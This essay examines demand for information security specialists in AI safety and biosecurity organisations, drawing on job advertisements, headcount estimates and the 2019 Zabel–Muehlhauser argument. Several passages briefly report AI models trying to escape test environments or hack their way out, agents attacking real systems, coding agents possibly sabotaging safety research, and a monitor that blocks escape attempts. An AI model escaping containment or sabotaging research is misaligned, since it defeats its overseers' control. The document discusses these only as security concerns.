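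Their main argument about AI, however, was that states and others would attack leading AI projects to steal the technology. A malicious or careless thief might then be the first to use a very powerful system. Fear of theft could also make an AI race more hectic and leave less time for safety work. These are reasons to guard AI companies even if safety researchers never discover anything dangerous.

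### Whether it applies to AI safety findings

The biosecurity argument applies best to findings that describe where a defence is weak and that an attacker would struggle to reproduce. Examples are a general method for breaking the safeguards of open-weight models, an elicitation technique that took experts months to find, and the background documents for a test of AI-assisted hacking. A single jailbreak against a commercial chatbot is not worth a specialist's time because an attacker could easily find another.

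The theft argument applies to capability insights, since they are part of the technology that Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states to steal. But alignment researchers also worry about engineers at rival companies, who may hear of an insight from a new colleague, and a security specialist can do little to prevent that.

The premise about attackers is also weaker here. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI shows that someone will steal an AI company's research discussions, but we can mostly only guess how much effort anyone would put into stealing a safety charity's test results.

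The case for security careers had shifted by April 2023, when 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, added information security to its priority paths. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* said attackers might steal instructions for making a virus or the details of a powerful AI model. The accompanying career review, by Bloomfield, kept the argument about information hazards and applied it to AI research laboratories, biology researchers and foundations that know the results of other groups' work. But it described harmful information as an extreme case and gave as much attention to fraud, ransom demands and leaks that damage trust.

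The current review, 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026), gives three main reasons to enter the field: outsiders might steal or manipulate models, an AI system might escape its controls, and countries cannot agree to limit AI unless they can check that others comply. Hazardous research findings are not among these reasons, and the review gives no indication that they were central to the argument in the 2019 essay. It covers only AI, so it may have left the biological cases to other pages.

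### What the specialists would do

Zabel and Muehlhauser listed the work they had in mind: building threat models; choosing, implementing and auditing safeguards; and advising on which research a group can do at an acceptable risk.

A specialist who joined Ines's group would first ask who might want her jailbreak method and which copy they would go for. Amateurs and criminals could use it, so stolen passwords and careless contractors matter more than hidden microphones. The group cannot afford every safeguard, so the specialist would rank them by how much risk each removes for its cost and inconvenience. Moving the method off the group chat would probably rank near the top. Later the specialist would check that the safeguards still work, for example by testing whether last year's contractor can log in.

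Advising on what to research is the least familiar of these tasks, but it may be the most useful for hazardous findings. Suppose the group has two proposals, one for another short attack method and one for a bank of several thousand test questions, and will accept at most a 5% chance of a leak. Either project would need three people, each with the 1% yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier. They would remember the attack method after the project ended, so the chance of a leak over five years is about 14%. To meet the limit, the specialist would have to cut each person's yearly risk to about 0.34%, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The question bank is too long to memorise, so if the group deletes it after a year, the chance of a leak is about 3% and the specialist can approve it. These figures are invented, but the comparison would hold even if they changed quite a lot.

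METR now wants roughly this kind of advice. According to *Chief Information Security Officer*, its job advertisement from September 2026, the new security chief will advise on partnerships, evaluation programmes and access to models before METR makes any commitment. A group that seeks such advice only after the data have arrived can no longer take the easiest option, which is to decline them.

Zabel and Muehlhauser also reported some researchers' view that a security mindset is useful for alignment research in general. Someone with this mindset asks how an adversary could make a system fail, and an alignment researcher has to ask something similar about an AI whose aims may be wrong. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought security experts could study how AI might automate hacking, or design cryptographic methods by which one AI project could prove facts about itself to another. Neither the mindset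 nor this work depends on keeping secrets.

In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for most of the leading companies before release, advertised a job that was half security support for research. The duties include working out how coding agents might leak private data or sabotage safety research. About another quarter of the job is securing a product. That leaves about a quarter for everything else, so it would be misleading to count the job as one more hire to protect secrets.

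### The search that found nobody

Open Philanthropy wanted a full-time expert to assess how well different security measures deter attackers, help its grantees adopt them, and build a field of people doing similar work. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested several reasons why it had not found one.

Senior security professionals repeatedly told the foundation that it was a seller's market. Talented candidates could manage large teams at well-known companies for six- to seven-figure salaries. A job at a foundation carried less prestige in their field and did not match any standard title, which put off candidates wary of career risks. The foundation also knew too little about security to judge candidates well.

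Some obstacles came from the nature of the work. The successful candidate would be a new insider who might see sensitive information and would learn where the grantees' systems were weak, so the foundation was unusually cautious. Secrecy made it harder to recruit security specialists, as MIRI had found with researchers. The foundation also worried that grantees might feel unable to refuse an adviser sent by their funder.

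The search is weak evidence of a general shortage. The foundation was filling a single post with an unusual mix of duties, and the essay does not state the salary offered or the number of people considered. A company with an ordinary security vacancy and a large budget might have filled it in a month. 80,000 Hours provided some support for a shortage in 2023, when it reported that people at AI laboratories often called security roles important and hard to fill. However, recruiters would probably tell a careers adviser this even if there were no general shortage.

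Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people already worried about catastrophic risks to fill these security roles. Such people might mind the unusual job description less, think harder about attacks by states, and know how to adjust for the unilateralist's curse. One reader commented that the essay had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google, which they were about to start.

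The essay also estimated that demand in 2019 was for about 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI, and that demand for more than 25 within ten years was more likely than not. It called demand for more than 75 at least "plausible" if the leading AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated. These estimates cover the jobs that organisations would want to fill, whether or not they found people for them.

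### What can be counted in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has repeated the 2019 estimate with the same definitions. The closest equivalent is a rough count in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* by Abbey Chaver, who works for the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. She listed organisations, guessed how many people at each had worked on relevant projects, and arrived at about 120 people, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time.

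| Area of work | People who have contributed |
|---|---|
| Keeping model weights and algorithms from being stolen | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Checking how others use computing power | 20–30 |
| Controlling who may use dangerous models | 2–10 |
| Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts | 5–15 |
| Preventing and detecting rogue AI deployments | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150, and her total is close to the middle. She describes the investigation as fairly shallow and thinks she probably missed independent and unpublished work.

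If the estimate of 40 to 60 people is about right, the forecast of more than 25 jobs has probably come true several years early. The comparison is loose because Chaver counted people who advance the field, including policy researchers, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast demand for security experts in jobs that reduce catastrophic risk. But a field with at least 40 full-time workers and jobs still unfilled very likely needs more than 25 experts.

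Whether demand has passed 75 depends on how one counts security staff at AI companies. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants hosted outside the company's website, describes nine security teams or specialities. An average of nine people in each would take Anthropic alone past 75. Most of them presumably do what security engineers do at any large cloud company, such as managing passwords, checking code and responding to break-ins. The 2019 essay leaves open whether all of them count as reducing catastrophic risk, because they help to protect a powerful model, or whether hardly any of them do.

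Groups that test AI models provide clearer evidence because their security teams visibly started from almost nothing. In March 2026, Apollo Research sought its "first dedicated security hire", who would report to the chief executive (*Principal Security Engineer*). By August it was advertising for both security engineers and security researchers (*AI Security Researcher*). One of its advertisements names three people on its combined infrastructure and security team. METR was also creating a dedicated security team. It had previously spread the work across several teams, and no one was responsible for some areas.

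| Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| METR, chief information security officer | $402,048–$578,583 |
| METR, platform engineer for application security | $328,000–$579,000 |
| Apollo, security engineer in San Francisco | $214,000–$280,000 |
| Apollo, security engineer in London | £144,000–£189,000 |

The second row comes from METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, and the Apollo figures come from a listing on the Effective Altruism jobs board. The median American information security analyst earned a little over $100,000 in 2021, so METR is not expecting candidates to accept low pay out of idealism. 80,000 Hours also finds that nonprofits and small companies in this field can match other security salaries. If such jobs are still hard to fill, low pay alone does not explain why.

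Job advertisements do not show how many specialists a group has hired. An advertisement may run for months because nobody suitable applied or because the organisation keeps hiring. METR and Apollo do not report how many applications they received or how long their searches lasted, so their vacancies are much better evidence of rising demand than of a shortage.

Funders have also sought security specialists. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question session about a hiring round, listed a "Security Associate / Lead" on its biosecurity team. That fits the 2019 argument, whose best example was biological, though little can be inferred about the duties from a job title. In 2026 the foundation was looking for a specialist in AI information security, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. The specialist would join a team that Muehlhauser now leads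 and that gave out more than $140 million in 2025. The specialist would choose which security projects to fund and would not need the skills to do the technical work. The foundation had earlier sought one expert to advise its grantees, and now it wanted someone to fund a whole field of such experts. It described finding people as a bigger constraint than money or anything else.

Its earlier grants supported the RAND centre that wrote the report on securing model weights, as well as Heron, which helps security professionals move into AI. Heron has run a four-month remote research fellowship for experienced people, and ERA, in Cambridge, advertised a residency in frontier AI security in 2026 on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. These programmes increase the number of people who know both AI and security, but their existence is not evidence of how many participants later find security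 jobs.

80,000 Hours now gives its advice mainly to people who already work in security. It tells them to start applying at once, because learning the relevant facts about AI is much easier than learning security. It sees the greatest need for people who work on infrastructure, hardware and the verification of agreements, and for the rare people who have deep security experience and understand how modern AI systems work. The field also has far more junior than senior people. Bloomfield's review three years earlier, by contrast, explained at length how a student or a help-desk worker could enter the field. Chaver, like 80,000 Hours, favors experienced people, and puts mid-career engineers from AI laboratories, large cloud companies and national security near the top of her list. If 80,000 Hours and Chaver are right, the shortage is mostly of people with ten years' experience, and training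 many new graduates would not relieve it soon.

The largest single figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), which reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, well before the July incidents made security headlines, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

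The 150 were general engineers whom Anthropic borrowed for a few months, not new security specialists. The company does not say how many worked on security rather than on reliability or privacy. Still, a firm under heavy commercial pressure doesn't stop building features for several months unless its leaders think the danger is serious.

### Findings, weights and agents

Anthropic made the move because it had a model that well-resourced attackers might want, its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older controls were not designed for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than anyone could secure it. It names the risks that someone might steal its intellectual property or model weights, that its own models might hack their way out, and that someone might turn a model against its systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly defines the company's security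 goal as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Research findings that would be dangerous if misused may count as "intellectual property", but Anthropic does not list them separately.

METR wants a platform engineer to build the barriers around the AI agents it tests. These agents include early versions of unreleased models and run untrusted code for days at a time. METR also wants specialists in cyberforensics, who would investigate incidents from inside the AI companies. That demand exists because agents have attacked real systems, and it would exist even if every finding in AI safety were harmless.

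METR also wants to protect confidential information about models and their developers, which it expects to become more valuable. Apollo cites the need to keep the trust of its partner laboratories. An outsider cannot separate concern about hazards from concern about confidentiality, because one file about an unreleased model can contain both a hazard and a trade secret, and METR could lose its access if either leaked. Neither of METR's two advertisements mentions harm to the public from a leak.

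Containing agents and protecting secrets are distinguishable in the published evidence because the tasks and adversaries differ. Apollo Research makes the same distinction when it says it is defending against "external and internal, human and non-human adversaries". Protection of model weights is sometimes identifiable too, since it requires special hardware and tight control of outgoing traffic. Hazardous findings cannot be separated from trade secrets in this evidence. Even Chaver's count puts weights and algorithms in one row.

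Spending figures would not help much, because many safeguards serve several purposes. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to copy weights, an AI agent to reach the internet, or a spy to send out a research memo. Any division of the cost among these purposes would be arbitrary.

If no finding were hazardous, Anthropic would still need to guard its weights, and METR would still need to contain agents and keep its partners' secrets. The jobs most likely to disappear are those of people who judge whether a result is too dangerous to share. The clearest example in AI safety is Conjecture's infohazard coordinator, a job the company gave to its chief executive rather than a security specialist. Biosecurity might lose more jobs, since dangerous information is often the subject of its research.

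A group might take information hazards very seriously and still write a job advertisement that mentions only its partners' trust, because every candidate understands trust and few know what an infohazard is. But showing that information hazards are driving the demand for security staff would require internal records, such as the reasons a group gave for creating a position.

### Contractors and shared specialists

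A small group could hire outside specialists for the few weeks a year when it needs them. METR (2026) listed working with security consultants among the duties in an advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, so it evidently relied partly on consultants before it set up its own team. Open Philanthropy gave Wavefront Security $206,464 to provide subsidised services to nonprofits. That is about half the lowest yearly pay METR now offers its security chief, and several charities could share the benefit.

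The discussion under Bloomfield's review contains two discouraging stories. In one, a company with charitable aims hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that would prevent it from achieving those aims. The contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the other, the security chief of a large technology company recommended that AI laboratories buy insurance against a break-in. When someone objected that insurance would not protect the public from a stolen model, the security chief first replied that nobody could sue the laboratory for that, but then agreed.

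The commenter who told these stories thought contractors were fine for well-defined technical jobs but poor at anything that required judgment about the mission. The reasoning is convincing, though two anecdotes are weak evidence. Most companies hire security firms to prevent losses to themselves, whereas the harm from leaked hazardous information falls mainly on other people. Another commenter concluded that a small consultancy of people who understand the mission could guide ordinary contractors, in which case the field needs fewer specialists than the careers advice implies. This seems right for charities. A group of 12 people does not need its own security chief, though it may need someone who can explain to a contractor why insurance would not make up for a leak.

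Sharing a security consultant adds risk when groups hold hazardous secrets, because a consultant who knows the weaknesses of ten groups is a better target than any one of them. Ines's group could let a contractor encrypt its laptops and set up its logins without revealing the jailbreak method. It should be more hesitant to let a contractor review its threat model, which describes where the method is kept.

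### Training researchers and giving up projects

Research groups could also teach researchers to protect their own findings. Researchers can learn to keep notes out of shared folders and passwords out of code, which no specialist can do for them. But the leak calculations showed that care helps little once many people know a secret, and a day's training does not prepare a researcher to investigate a break-in.

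Anthropic's reassignment of product engineers to security is more encouraging. If they could do useful security work within months, much of the shortage may be of people to direct the work rather than people to do it. But Anthropic had experienced teams to set the tasks and decide when they were finished. A charity whose researchers spent a month on security would have nobody to tell them what to do first, which is the strongest reason to hire a few senior people.

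A group can also avoid the hazard by not doing the research, which requires no security because there are no copies to steal. Bostrom recommended considering this, and it is probably the best choice when a project would produce a major capability insight and only a modest gain in safety. But it is a poor general policy. Zabel and Muehlhauser complained that fear of information hazards was already keeping their foundation and its grantees from studying important parts of biological risk. And if cautious groups avoid every dangerous subject, less cautious ones will be left to do the work.

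A less drastic option is to postpone the work. Business Today, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security first. It also reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to stop training new models. Their concern is how the models behave rather than leaked findings, but the choice is similar. Even a well-staffed company's work can get ahead of its security, and waiting is then the only safeguard it can add quickly. A safety group that has spent a year searching for a specialist may be in the same position.

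### AI tools that do security work

The newest alternative is to let AI do the work. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in their first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the whole previous year, according to Mozilla figures cited by 80,000 Hours. According to a notice for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Claude helps the company find weaknesses in its own code. Anthropic also uses its models to look for ways out of its test environments, and has built an automatic monitor that blocks agents' escape attempts and alerts a person.

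A small charity cannot pay someone to read access logs overnight, so a language model that does this cheaply could be a great help. Software could also scan old documents for stray copies of a sensitive method. But such a tool needs access to the files it checks, so it requires the same precautions as any other AI assistant.

Evidence so far indicates that these tools have not reduced the demand for people. Anthropic had some of the best tools in April 2026 and still needed to move its engineers. Its experience with faulty training environments suggests one reason. Automated monitors flagged faults faster than staff could examine them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. Finding more weaknesses also creates more work for the people who repair them, and the right repair may be less obvious than it is for a browser bug.

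AI also adds directly to security work. Apollo's staff put about 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, through AI agents each month. Apollo Research's *Security Engineer* says this makes the organisation "both a target and a testbed". Every agent needs an identity, limits on what it can access and someone to notice when it misbehaves. Over the next few years AI may well take over routine checking, which would ease the shortage of junior staff more than the shortage of senior staff. Deciding whether a finding is worth protecting, and whom to trust with it, depends on knowledge of the people involved that is seldom logged.
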